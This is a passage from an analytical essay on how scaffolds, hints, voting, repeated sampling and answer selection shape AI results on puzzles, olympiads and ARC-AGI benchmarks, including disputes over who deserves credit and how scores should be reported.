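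Humans did almost all the planning in this run. The researchers chose the procedure, made each move a separate job and specified what each agent would see. They say they wanted to test "execution" separately from "insight", and that models most often suggest this procedure when nobody supplies one. GPT-4.1 mini might therefore have found it unaided, but the researchers didn't test this.

The successes and failures on the Tower of Hanoi came from very different divisions of work:

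| Set-up | Who supplied the procedure | Who carried it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's ordinary prompt | The model | The model, in one answer | Broke down from 7 or 8 disks |
| Apple's prompt with the algorithm | The researchers | The model, in one answer | Broke down at about the same size |
| Lawsen's request for a program | The model, probably from training | A computer | Very high accuracy with 15 disks |
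| MAKER | The researchers | The model, one move at a time, with a scaffold keeping the position and counting votes | Solved 20 disks |

MAKER's success shows that an unreliable model can execute a very long procedure when the steps are small and its mistakes are mostly independent. It is not evidence that GPT-4.1 mini can plan a million moves, because an ordinary program with the same two-part rule could solve the 20-disk puzzle in seconds.

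A preliminary experiment in the same paper left more of the planning to the model. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and recombine the answers, and others voted on the proposals. Using GPT-4.1 mini throughout, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and 95% of the six-digit ones. People supplied only the general instruction to split and vote, whereas entrants in the 2023 multiplication contest had written the splitting method themselves.

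### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and usually makes the same mistake otherwise, voting with k = 3 lowers its chance of success on that step to about 23%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checker Jumping. Their prompts supplied a much better procedure than Apple's search. They described the positions from which the puzzle can't be solved and told the model to make any legal move that avoided them. A model that follows this rule always has a safe move and never needs to backtrack.

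On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had a low error rate at every step, which explains why voting suits that puzzle. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 of each colour. Different models struggled with largely different steps, so the difficulty depended partly on the model.

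When the models made mistakes, they had usually chosen a good move but written down the new board incorrectly. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to drop a red checker from a long row of them, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The main difficulty here was copying the rest of the position correctly, which Stechly and colleagues' one-digit calculations did not involve.

The paper's scaffold, also called LEAD, samples several independent answers from the model at each step. If they disagree, it also samples the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and takes a vote on what these longer answers imply for the current step. Starting one position earlier can help because a model sometimes gets a hard step right when it reaches that step from an easier one.

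With 11 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved the puzzle 14% of the time one step at a time, 76% with ordinary voting and 100% with LEAD. With 12, the figures were 0%, 16% and 56%. With 17, which takes 323 moves, GPT-5.2 reached 80% using LEAD, but it used about 43.5 million tokens per solution.

A change of notation might achieve some of this much more easily. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares so that the model no longer has to copy long rows of identical letters, but they leave this for future work. The prompt behind the second A::B prize had numbered its symbols in much the same way.

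## Olympiad problems: general tips, problem-specific hints and contest conditions

On the Tower of Hanoi, models usually knew the method but made mistakes carrying it out. In olympiad mathematics, the difficulty lies more in finding the method. A finished proof may take only a page or two, but a solver can spend hours looking for the right approach, so one sentence that names it could help a lot.

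The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and every problem is worth seven points. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 points out of 42, the equivalent of five perfect solutions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored 35.

### What the two companies disclosed

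OpenAI used an unreleased experimental model. The company said the model read the official problem statements and worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet, according to the round-up *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The announcement, quoted in the LessWrong thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, adds that three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. It attributes the result to more test-time computation but doesn't give an amount. The programmer Simon Willison also noted that OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company hadn't trained the model specifically for the IMO.

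DeepMind disclosed more help. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) report that their model explored several possible solutions in parallel and finished within the time limit. DeepMind had given it extra training on proofs and problem-solving, a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and "some general hints and tips" on approaching IMO problems. The announcement doesn't quote the tips.

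According to the round-up, these tips and solutions resemble the preparation that students get from their coaches, and contestants put orders of magnitude more effort into IMO-specific preparation. That seems fair, although a student can't take worked solutions into the exam. As described, the tips were general advice and not hints for particular problems, so DeepMind's result belongs with contests that allow the best general prompt. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* thought that both companies claimed to have given no hints of any sort, but for DeepMind that can only be true of hints for particular problems.

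No formal rules covered AI entries at the IMO in 2025. DeepMind's announcement quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming DeepMind's 35 points. But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that he also said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", the amount of computing or whether humans were involved. In *IMO 2025* (sragavan99, 2025), one of that year's graders objected even to the phrase "officially graded", because consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from going through the IMO's full grading process.

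The problems also made a score of 35 points less informative than it sounds. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An IMO usually has two hard problems, but this one had only one, which was exceptionally hard, and the other five were fairly approachable by IMO standards. A system that could solve medium problems but no hard ones would have scored 35.

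### Tao's altered exams

The mathematician Terence Tao responded to the announcements in a thread on Mastodon that July. He wrote that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with its resources, the help it gets and how people report the results, though people tend to treat a task as either within AI's ability or beyond it. He asked readers to imagine a national team of six students whose leader may change the exam. The right-hand column of the table below adds a counterpart for each change.

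| Change to the students' exam | A counterpart in an AI entry |
|---|---|
| Students get days for each question, or a machine that speeds up time for them | A large token budget, or many runs at once |
| The leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient form | Experts translated the 2024 problems into formal languages for DeepMind's earlier system |
| Students may use calculators, textbooks, proof software or the internet | DeepMind's collection of worked solutions |
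| All six students work on the same problem and share their progress | Parallel attempts that the system combines |
| The leader suggests promising approaches and steers students away from bad ones | A person adds "use induction" to one problem |
| The leader submits only the best of the six answers | A program or person picks one attempt out of many |
| A team without a good answer quietly withdraws | A company doesn't announce a poor result |

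The students still write every solution in all of these versions. Yet a team that would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under some of them. Scientific American's article makes the same point about picking one attempt out of many, which it compares to students working separately and then handing in only the best solution. (An ARC-AGI-1 entrant in 2024 chose among thousands of attempts per puzzle.)

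Tao therefore said he wouldn't comment on any self-reported competition result unless the entrant had disclosed the method before the competition. Otherwise, an entrant could choose a flattering format afterwards. Suppose a company tries five set-ups, each with an independent 30% chance of a gold-level score. At least one will reach gold about 83% of the time, and the company can then truthfully describe that set-up.

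A commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* read Tao as setting out the conditions for a proper comparison between AI and humans, which OpenAI wasn't trying to meet. That reading seems right. Tao's argument undermines statements such as "this model is better than that one" or "this model is as good as a gold medallist", which depend on both sides having had similar help. It doesn't make any published proof less correct, and by Branwen's rule a correct proof shows that some set-up can produce it.

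### Two extra sentences

In the same week, Huang and Yang (2025) reported a similar result with a model that anyone could use. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, they reported correct solutions to the first five of the six problems.

Their scaffold has Gemini write a solution and then review and improve it. Gemini then acts as a grader and lists the errors and gaps in the proof. It checks that list for false alarms and revises the solution, and the cycle repeats. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the grading step five times. Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and Huang and Yang saw it use nearly all of them on almost every first attempt. Each further step gave it a fresh budget, much like Tao's extra time. Huang and Yang allowed no web search, code or other tools.

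The independent project MathArena had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same problems without this scaffold. Even with a procedure that picked the best of 32 answers, Gemini scored 31.6%, or about 13 points. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, notes that this was the best of the public models tested and still too low for a bronze medal. Simply taking many samples was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement must have come from the reviewing and revising or from hints. (Huang and Yang judged their own proofs, while MathArena graded the baseline, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.)

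Huang and Yang added hints to two problems. After the statement of problem 1, they wrote "Let us try to solve the problem by induction." After problem 2, they wrote "Let us try to solve the problem by analytic geometry", which means turning the figure into coordinates and equations. Excluding those two problems, the first version of the paper had three unaided solutions, worth 21 points.

Problem 1 shows how much work such a hint leaves for the solver. It gives a triangular grid with n points along each side, and n different lines that together cover every point. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The solver must find how many of the lines can be sunny.

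Induction means proving the smallest case and then showing how each larger case follows from the one before. The edge of the triangle contains 3n − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side can cover at most two of them. If n is greater than 3, n such lines would cover too few edge points (at most 2n), so at least one line must run along a side. Removing it leaves the same puzzle with n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny lines. This can be repeated until n is 3, where the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3, and the answer is the same for every larger n.

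The added sentence suggests going down from n to n − 1. It doesn't mention counting the points on the edge, which makes that step work, and it doesn't help with the case of three lines. On problem 2, the hint left mostly calculation to do. Huang and Yang report that Gemini's first attempt was correct except for small slips that the grading step caught.

### How much search a hint saves

Huang and Yang answer "both yes and no" to the question of whether the induction sentence was a hint. It pointed Gemini in the right direction. But induction is a standard method for proving statements about whole numbers, so they argue that a system with many agents would assign at least one of them to try it anyway. On this view, the hint mainly saved computation.

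A rough estimate supports them. A list of general methods for olympiad combinatorics might have about 20 entries, such as induction, contradiction, colouring, counting something in two ways, and looking at the largest or smallest case. Suppose only one of them works on a given problem, and a run that uses it succeeds half the time. A model told which method to use needs two runs on average. If it picks a method at random for each run, it needs 40 runs on average. By Pass's measure, the hint is worth about 4.3 bits.

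A first attempt and its improvement can together use 65,536 thinking tokens. Forty such runs could use about 2.6 million, compared with 131,000 for two, not counting grading. The difference is large, but Huang and Yang could have run a search of roughly that size, since they sampled 20 first attempts at problem 3, which had no hint.

The real saving was probably smaller, because a model doesn't choose methods at random. If Gemini would have chosen induction in one run out of three without the hint, the hint shortened the search only by a factor of three. Geometry also has fewer general methods, perhaps half a dozen, so "use analytic geometry" should shorten the search by a factor of six at most if all are equally likely.

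The same hint would help a human contestant much more. Students have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so trying 20 methods would leave four and a half minutes for each. A team leader who whispered "induction" would plainly be cheating. A computer system can try all 20 methods at once, so the hint saves money but not necessarily time.

But this defence works only if the method is on a list that someone could write before seeing the problem. "Induction" would be on any such list, but "count the points on the edge of the triangle" wouldn't, and nobody can say how many suggestions that specific a model would have to try first. The system must also recognise which attempt succeeded. Gemini was checking its own work, so it could easily miss the same error every time. If its mistakes were instead independent, and each check passed a faulty proof 20% of the time, a faulty proof would survive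 five checks only about once in 3,000 times.

Even a general method becomes a problem-specific hint when a person attaches it to one problem. Huang and Yang didn't put "try induction" before all six problems, and it would have been bad advice for the geometry one. The many-agent system in their argument could fairly have replaced that choice, but it would have had to spend compute on the other 19 attempts. That system was only hypothetical in the first version of the paper.

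### Removing the hints

For the third version, Huang and Yang reran problems 1 and 2 without the two sentences and changed nothing else. Gemini solved both but used more computation. In the fourth version, they also used the scaffold with Grok 4 and GPT-5, and each model solved the same five problems without hints. In MathArena's best-of-32 results, Grok 4 scored 21.4% and GPT-5 scored 38.1%.

This is good evidence that the hints weren't necessary. Gemini's new solution to problem 1 still begins by settling the case of three lines, so it seems to have found much the same plan by itself. But the paper describes the extra computation only as "higher", so readers can't tell how much the hints had shortened the search. The original title was still premature, because the evidence for an unaided gold-level score came only in the third version.

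Better evidence for the scaffold came from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. This was a proper held-out test. Huang and Yang had published their code before the contest, and MathArena ran the tests, so the pair had no chance to read the problems and suggest a method. Gemini scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the scaffold, which would have moved it from 92nd place to third among 434 contestants. However, all three models failed on problem 6 of the IMO, so reviewing and revising didn't help when the models never found the idea they needed.

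### Conditions at the 2026 olympiad

The following July, companies received the IMO problems only after the human contestants had sat the exam, and had to send their solutions to the IMO's organisers by a set deadline for grading. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) as saying that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention during the test.

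Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote's dots-note-3.0 solved all six problems, for a perfect score of 42. Huawei's Celia also got a perfect score, but only seven of the 666 human contestants did.

The ban on intervention would rule out Huang and Yang's two sentences, because a person chose them after reading the problems. It wouldn't by itself rule out general tips, a library of solutions or a scaffold that makes thousands of attempts, as long as everything ran automatically. These conditions remove several of Tao's objections, but the press reports mention no limit on computing, so a perfect score doesn't show how much searching the system did.

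InternetUA also reports an unofficial test in which Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four AI systems and said each scored 42 points. With so many perfect scores, the 2026 problems can no longer show which system is better, and a hint could reduce the computing needed but couldn't raise the score.

That summer's artificial intelligence olympiad set out its conditions for AI entrants in more detail beforehand. Its rules (IOAI, 2026) required organisations to register by 15 July for the August contest. Entrants were to receive the tasks at the start of each human round and have six hours to submit on each of two days. This is much closer to what Tao asked for, because the organiser chose the format before anyone had a result to defend.

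### When the hidden rules are the answer

Contestants at the International Linguistics Olympiad have to find the rules, whereas in mathematics a solver knows the rules and looks for a proof. A typical linguistics problem gives some sentences in a language the contestants have probably never seen, with translations. They must work out the grammar, use it to translate new sentences and explain it to the jury. A hint such as "this ending marks the past tense" would give away part of the answer, since the jury awards points for stating such rules.

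Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, ran an open contest on that year's five problems, which they divided into 14 tasks. Entrants submitted a model with a program to run it, and could retrain the model as well as change its prompt, so this was broader than a prompt contest. The limits were strict:

| Limit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Members of the olympiad's jury and problem committee uploaded the problems privately | No entrant could write a hint for a particular problem |
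| One NVIDIA T4 graphics processor with 16 GB of memory | Models of about 14 billion parameters were the largest that fitted, in compressed form |
| 30 minutes per submission | Little time for retries or voting |
| No network access | No looking things up and no calls to a stronger model |
| Ten submissions a day, for a month | Up to about 300 scores to learn from |
| Two submissions per team in the final ranking | Entrants had to choose before seeing the final scores |

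After each run, entrants saw a score for eight of the tasks. The final ranking covered those eight and six others for which they had seen no scores, so it was only partly a test on fresh material. Still, entrants could learn much less from a score than from the problem itself. They could use it to adjust general settings, but not to find out what a verb ending meant.

The 46 teams made 731 submissions. The winner scored 19.79 out of 100, while the organisers' best example program, which used the same Qwen model, scored 9.40. Much of the gain seems to have come from better settings and handling of answers, while retraining on old puzzles didn't help. One such setting was a default penalty for repeating characters, which the leading entrants switched off because words in these languages often repeat them. This stopped the software from discouraging correct answers without giving the model any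 information about the grammar, so it was pure elicitation.

Small differences in the ranking meant little. The rules made every submission public, so entrants could copy each other, and the first and fifth entries ran the same script apart from blank spaces. They still scored 19.79 and 16.73, a gap of three points, which is larger than the average gain of 2.08 from having the model vote among several answers.

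The organisers also tested larger models without these limits, and the olympiad's jury graded some of the results as it would a student's. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, enough for a gold medal and fourth place among the 255 human contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver, and the winning small system scored 5.9. The computing budgets were too different for these scores to show much about who wrote the better prompt.

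Even an official problem statement can contain a hint. Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and background information from the problems, and for most languages the scores changed little. But on the problem about Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, the average score fell by 5.8 points. One item in that problem was "nkéli dnye" ("English language"), so a solver who saw the name Yélî Dnye could guess that "dnye" means "language".

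The wording of a question helped Gemini in the same problem. Gemini at first explained some of the language's words incorrectly, by assuming that doubling a colour term produced the name of an object. When a later question was directly about how the colour terms were formed, Gemini switched to the correct explanation that doubling produces some colour terms and comparison produces others. The jurors concluded that Gemini could in principle have found the right rules earlier.

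## ARC-AGI-1 in 2024: thousands of attempts and the question of who solved it

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer hidden rules from a few examples, as in linguistics olympiad problems. Each example is a pair of coloured grids. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published it in 2019 to test how well a program handles tasks it couldn't prepare for. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a contest with a target score of 85%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the contest's private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% that year.

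Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, usually three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver gets a new input and must produce its output with every cell correct. In an easy made-up example, the inputs have scattered blue cells, the outputs have blue columns, and the rule is to extend each blue cell to the top and bottom of the grid.

The solver can also test a guess against the given pairs, because a rule that doesn't reproduce the given outputs must be wrong. The best-known entries of 2024 depended on this check.

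### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

When ARC Prize simply gave the public puzzles to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, it solved 9% of them. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported 50% with the same model after about six days of work. As Greenblatt (2024) explains in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, a script ran the following steps on each puzzle:

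1. It showed GPT-4o the grids as images and as text. Where the grids kept their size, the text also listed the cells in each connected shape and, in some prompts, the cells that changed.
2. It supplied handwritten worked examples of careful reasoning, with one set for puzzles in which the grid changes size and another for the rest. GPT-4o then had to reason about the rule and write it as a Python program.
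3. It collected about 5,000 such programs and ran each one on the given inputs.
4. Unless plenty of programs already reproduced every given output, it picked the 12 that came closest. It showed GPT-4o what each had produced and asked for corrected versions, about 3,000 in all.
5. It ran the programs that fitted all the examples on the new input, and submitted the three outputs that the most programs agreed on.

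ARC's original rules allowed three guesses per puzzle. With two, Greenblatt's score would have been 48%.

He also measured how much the parts of this method contributed:

| Set-up | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Separate prompts for the two kinds of puzzle, and more detailed text grids | 1,024 | 27% |
| The same, with lists of changed cells and different worked examples | 1,024 | 30% |
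| The same again, with more tries | 2,048 | 34% |
| Several prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| All of this, with revision of near misses | about 8,000 | 50% |

The scores come from 100 puzzles and have a standard error of about five points, so small differences between them are uncertain. Greenblatt estimated that the simplest prompt would have needed about 43,000 programs per puzzle to reach 37%, and that his best prompt would have needed 100,000 to reach 50% without revision. By these estimates, better prompts cut the number of programs needed by a factor of roughly eight, and revision cut it by a factor of about 12.

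Much of the help in the prompts was with reading the puzzle. GPT-4o couldn't extract the colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12, and it did so poorly even at 8 by 8. Providing the grids as text got around this problem, much as new symbols had made A::B puzzles easier to read.

The public puzzles had been online for years and GPT-4o had probably seen them in training, so ARC Prize also ran a version of the method on 100 "semi-private" puzzles that weren't online. Chollet and colleagues report that Greenblatt's entry scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the semi-private ones, so memorised answers can't explain much of the result. The leaderboard run used about 2,000 programs per puzzle, which probably accounts for most of the drop from 50%.

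This check mattered because an earlier system had scored 52% on the public puzzles but only 34% on the private ones. Greenblatt had announced his 50% as a record, but later wrote that he wouldn't have if he had known about the earlier system's public score.

### Limits on time and money

Greenblatt spent about $40,000 on model calls, including his experiments, and used over 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as earlier entries. This would have been impossible in the main contest, where ARC Prize gave each entry one P100 graphics processor for up to 12 hours and no internet access, which ruled out GPT-4o.

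A secondary leaderboard allowed commercial models. Entrants could spend up to 12 hours and $10,000 on 500 puzzles, or $20 per puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the organisers would refund at most $2,500 of a record-breaking entry's costs, partly to encourage entrants to make their programs cheaper.

Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, took the lead on this leaderboard in December 2024 with 53.6%, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (Berman, 2024), he compares his method to evolution. The model first writes 250 programs. If none fits all the examples, the script ranks them by how many example grids they get completely right, then by how many individual cells. In one track, it asks the model for ten revisions of each of the ten best programs, then repeats the process with the results.

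This ranking can discard useful ideas. If 30 programs solve only the first two examples and one solves only the third, the top ten would all fail the third. A parallel track therefore puts several programs into one prompt so that the model can combine them. For each example, it includes at least one program that solves it, if possible.

Berman tested whether repeated revision helped on 60 training puzzles, with 200 model calls on each. Writing all 200 programs in one round solved 42 puzzles, and writing them in four rounds of 50 solved 45. That difference could be due to chance. But 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later rounds, and the single-round version produced many programs that were wrong by only a cell or two.

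| Entry | Model alone | With the script | Programs per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, GPT-4o | 5% | 43% | about 2,000 |
| Berman, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 53.6% | up to 500 |

All these scores are for the semi-private puzzles, and the figures for the models alone come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The two scripts added almost the same amount, 38 points for Greenblatt's and 39.6 for Berman's. Berman needed far fewer programs, but he also started with a better model, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution beats Greenblatt's single round of revision.

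Even with one model and no outside script to test programs, the score depended on the budget. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) describes how ARC Prize tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that December with 6 and with 1,024 samples per puzzle. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet says o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had already argued in September that no single score is objective when the amount of computing a system uses can vary.

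### The Manifold dispute

The description of a Manifold market, *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*, said it would resolve YES if someone publicly demonstrated "GPT4 or Claude Opus solving at least 50%" of the puzzles that year. Greenblatt reported exactly 50%, which met the threshold in the description but not the one in the title, and one trader thought he needed another point. The longer argument was about whether GPT-4o had solved the puzzles at all.

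A trader called SashaPomirkovany said ChatGPT hadn't solved ARC. He would have accepted text versions of the grids, detailed instructions for different types of puzzle, and several tries with prompts explaining the model's mistakes. He would not accept a script that wrote thousands of prompts, calculated which programs were best and built new prompts from them. He wrote that "Ryan Greenblatt's script solves ARC by generating 8000 prompts for ChatGpt".

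Another trader, Sjeyua, replied that the script and the model complemented each other and that neither could have done it alone. Greenblatt wrote the script once, and it ran unchanged on every puzzle. Sjeyua argued that either the script contained some general intelligence, or it amplified what was in the model, or ARC was a poor test of general intelligence. SashaPomirkovany answered that in the first case the script should get the credit.

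SashaPomirkovany then proposed changing the puzzles slightly to test which could adapt: the human, the script or ChatGPT. If the grids were heptagons instead of rectangles, for example, the script would fail until a person rewrote it. He concluded that only the human could adapt.

This shows that the script was specialised, but it is a poor way to tell who found the rules. A script written for rectangular grids would fail on heptagons before GPT-4o did any reasoning about them. A fairer test would keep the format and change the rules, which ARC already does, because each puzzle has its own rule. The same script handled hundreds of puzzles, including unseen ones, and it contained no list of rules to choose from, so GPT-4o had to propose a new program each time.

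SashaPomirkovany also pointed to the separate prompts for puzzles in which the grid changes size. A person certainly supplied that distinction, but the set-up that introduced it also had better text grids and still scored only two points more than the simplest prompt. His line is also hard to defend at the revision step, because he would have let someone explain the model's mistakes to it, and Greenblatt's script did the same automatically, about 3,000 times.

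Another way to divide the credit is to remove one part at a time. Without the script, GPT-4o drops to 9% on the public puzzles. Without GPT-4o, the script has no programs to test, and Greenblatt points out that random Python programs wouldn't help. A purpose-built search is a tougher comparison, since ARC Prize says that brute force without AI can solve at least half of ARC, though beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of intelligence by itself. Reaching 50% with 8,000 programs in an ordinary programming language is better evidence, because the model must have proposed programs fairly close to the right one.

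A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected instead that the model hadn't come up with a strategy of its own, because a human had studied the style of question and devised a method that passed some of the work to GPT-4o. Greenblatt replied that people don't talk about human organisations or education this way. Giving someone a structure, worked examples and many tries doesn't mean you did the thinking for them.

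Both are partly right. Greenblatt devised the strategy of writing, testing and revising programs, and GPT-4o worked out the rule of each solved puzzle. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o could sometimes infer an unfamiliar rule, which Chollet had doubted. But "GPT-4o scores 50% on ARC" would mislead anyone who expected to get that score by just pasting in the puzzles.

The market's creator, Lonis, said the public leaderboard would decide, and that it accepted hybrid entries. Greenblatt's entry stood at 42% there. SashaPomirkovany objected that ChatGPT itself was at 9%, and some traders wanted Lonis to cancel the market. With the argument unsettled, traders put the chance of YES at 28%. Lonis's criterion points to NO, because 42% was too low and Berman's 53.6% came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the market didn't name. (Scaffolds caused a larger dispute with ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.)

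### Recognising the right answer

By the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n tries, thousands of programs can make up for a tiny chance of success on each. Suppose p is one in 1,000:

| Programs | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that one picked at random is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 99.97% | 0.1% |

Extra tries don't help without a way to recognise the right program. ARC's examples provide an imperfect one, since a wrong program can fit three examples by luck. Out of 8,000 programs, about eight would be right. If one wrong program in 10,000 also fitted the examples, about one wrong program would pass. If one in 100 did, about 80 would pass. Voting can still help in that case, because the eight right programs all give the same output while the wrong ones may disagree.

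Greenblatt's score rose much more slowly than the scores in this table, by about three points each time the number of programs doubled. This is probably because p varies enormously between puzzles, so each doubling adds only a few more solutions. He estimated that his full method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%.

Berman notes that ARC solutions are unusually easy to check. Huang and Yang had no comparable check for olympiad proofs and relied on Gemini's own grading.

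### Selecting with the answer key

Greenblatt's script selected programs using only the examples given in the puzzle, which every solver is entitled to use. It could therefore run on a puzzle whose answer nobody knew, unlike a system that keeps trying until someone with the answer key tells it to stop.

The best-known case is *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, a paper from June 2023. Zhang, Florin and colleagues collected 4,550 questions from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They reported that GPT-4, with prompt engineering, got a perfect score on a test set of 288 questions without images.

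GPT-4 also did the grading. For each answer, the grader received the question, the correct solution and the answer, and gave a mark from 0 to 5. Any question without full marks went on to the next prompting method:

| Methods used so far | Share solved |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 90% |
| With similar solved questions as examples | 93% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 95% |
| With the model criticising its own answer | 97% |
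| With the model playing the part of experts | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that each technique improved performance. But the figures in this table could not fall, because the system kept every success and retried only the failures. Asking the same question again might have produced a similar rise, and the table doesn't include that comparison. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guessed at random would get the right answer at least once in five independent tries about 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.763).

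Within days, three MIT students (Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow) published a critique, *What follows is a critical analysis*. They compared the model to a student who sees the answers just before the test. They objected to the repeated prompting and also found that the examples leaked answers. For each failed question, the system had looked up the three most similar questions and pasted them into the prompt with their solutions. Some were nearly identical to the test question, so the prompt contained the answer or something very close to it. About 4% of the test questions also lacked information needed to solve them, such as a diagram, which makes a perfect score suspicious in itself.

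The students then began to rerun the first step, in which GPT-4 saw only the question and had one try. Of the first 96 answers they graded, about 58% were correct, 32% were wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. These grades were preliminary, but 58% is far below the reported 90%, and retries and leaked examples can't explain the gap because this step had neither. GPT-4 was probably too generous as a grader, even though it was given the solution.

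Iddo Drori, one of the paper's senior authors, withdrew it nine days after its release. The notice gave a different reason for the withdrawal, which was that the team hadn't received permission to release the data or the model they had trained on it.

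## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: one model, very different scores under different scaffolds

In March 2026, ARC Prize moved from grid puzzles to small video games, and the argument over Greenblatt's script started again. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two official scores on the same hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both tests used the same weights, and the main difference was how much the model could remember from one move to the next.

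### Games without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026), nobody tells the player what the controls do, what the rules are or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and their public names are codes such as ls20, because a descriptive name could be a clue. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

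The multiplication and A::B contests allowed prompts to state the task rules. In ARC-AGI-3, finding the rules is most of the task, so a prompt that stated them would give away much of the answer.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a model completes a level in a actions, and h is the human baseline, then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)².

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, which is about where ARC Prize cuts the run off. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

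Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning or tool calls, so a scaffold can let the model try thousands of moves on its own copy of the game without losing any points.

ARC Prize's slogan in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) was that humans score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that at least two people completed each game in the final set. The slogan therefore doesn't mean that a typical person gets a perfect score.

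ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55 "semi-private" games, whose content the models' companies necessarily receive during the test. A further 55 games are fully private and are used for the prize competition. Since 2025, ARC Prize has counted only scores on hidden tasks as verified.

The public and semi-private games also differ in difficulty, so scores on them aren't directly comparable. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public set "materially easier", and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on it and 1.5% on the semi-private set. But by November, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* described the public games as the harder ones, without explaining the change.

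### The launch rule: no scaffold

For the official leaderboard, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In the rest of it, ARC Prize told the model to reply with the exact action to take and explained that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper justifies the rule on the grounds that the benchmark should measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a system designed to beat it. ARC Prize wanted to test models the way it tested people, who arrived at its testing centre knowing nothing about the games. The rule was meant to exclude both preparation for particular games the designer has seen and preparation for ARC-AGI-3 in general, such as training on similar games or writing prompts with strategies for this format.

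Some invented lines show the difference:

| Line in a prompt | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| "Keep notes on what each action does." | Advice for almost any unfamiliar task |
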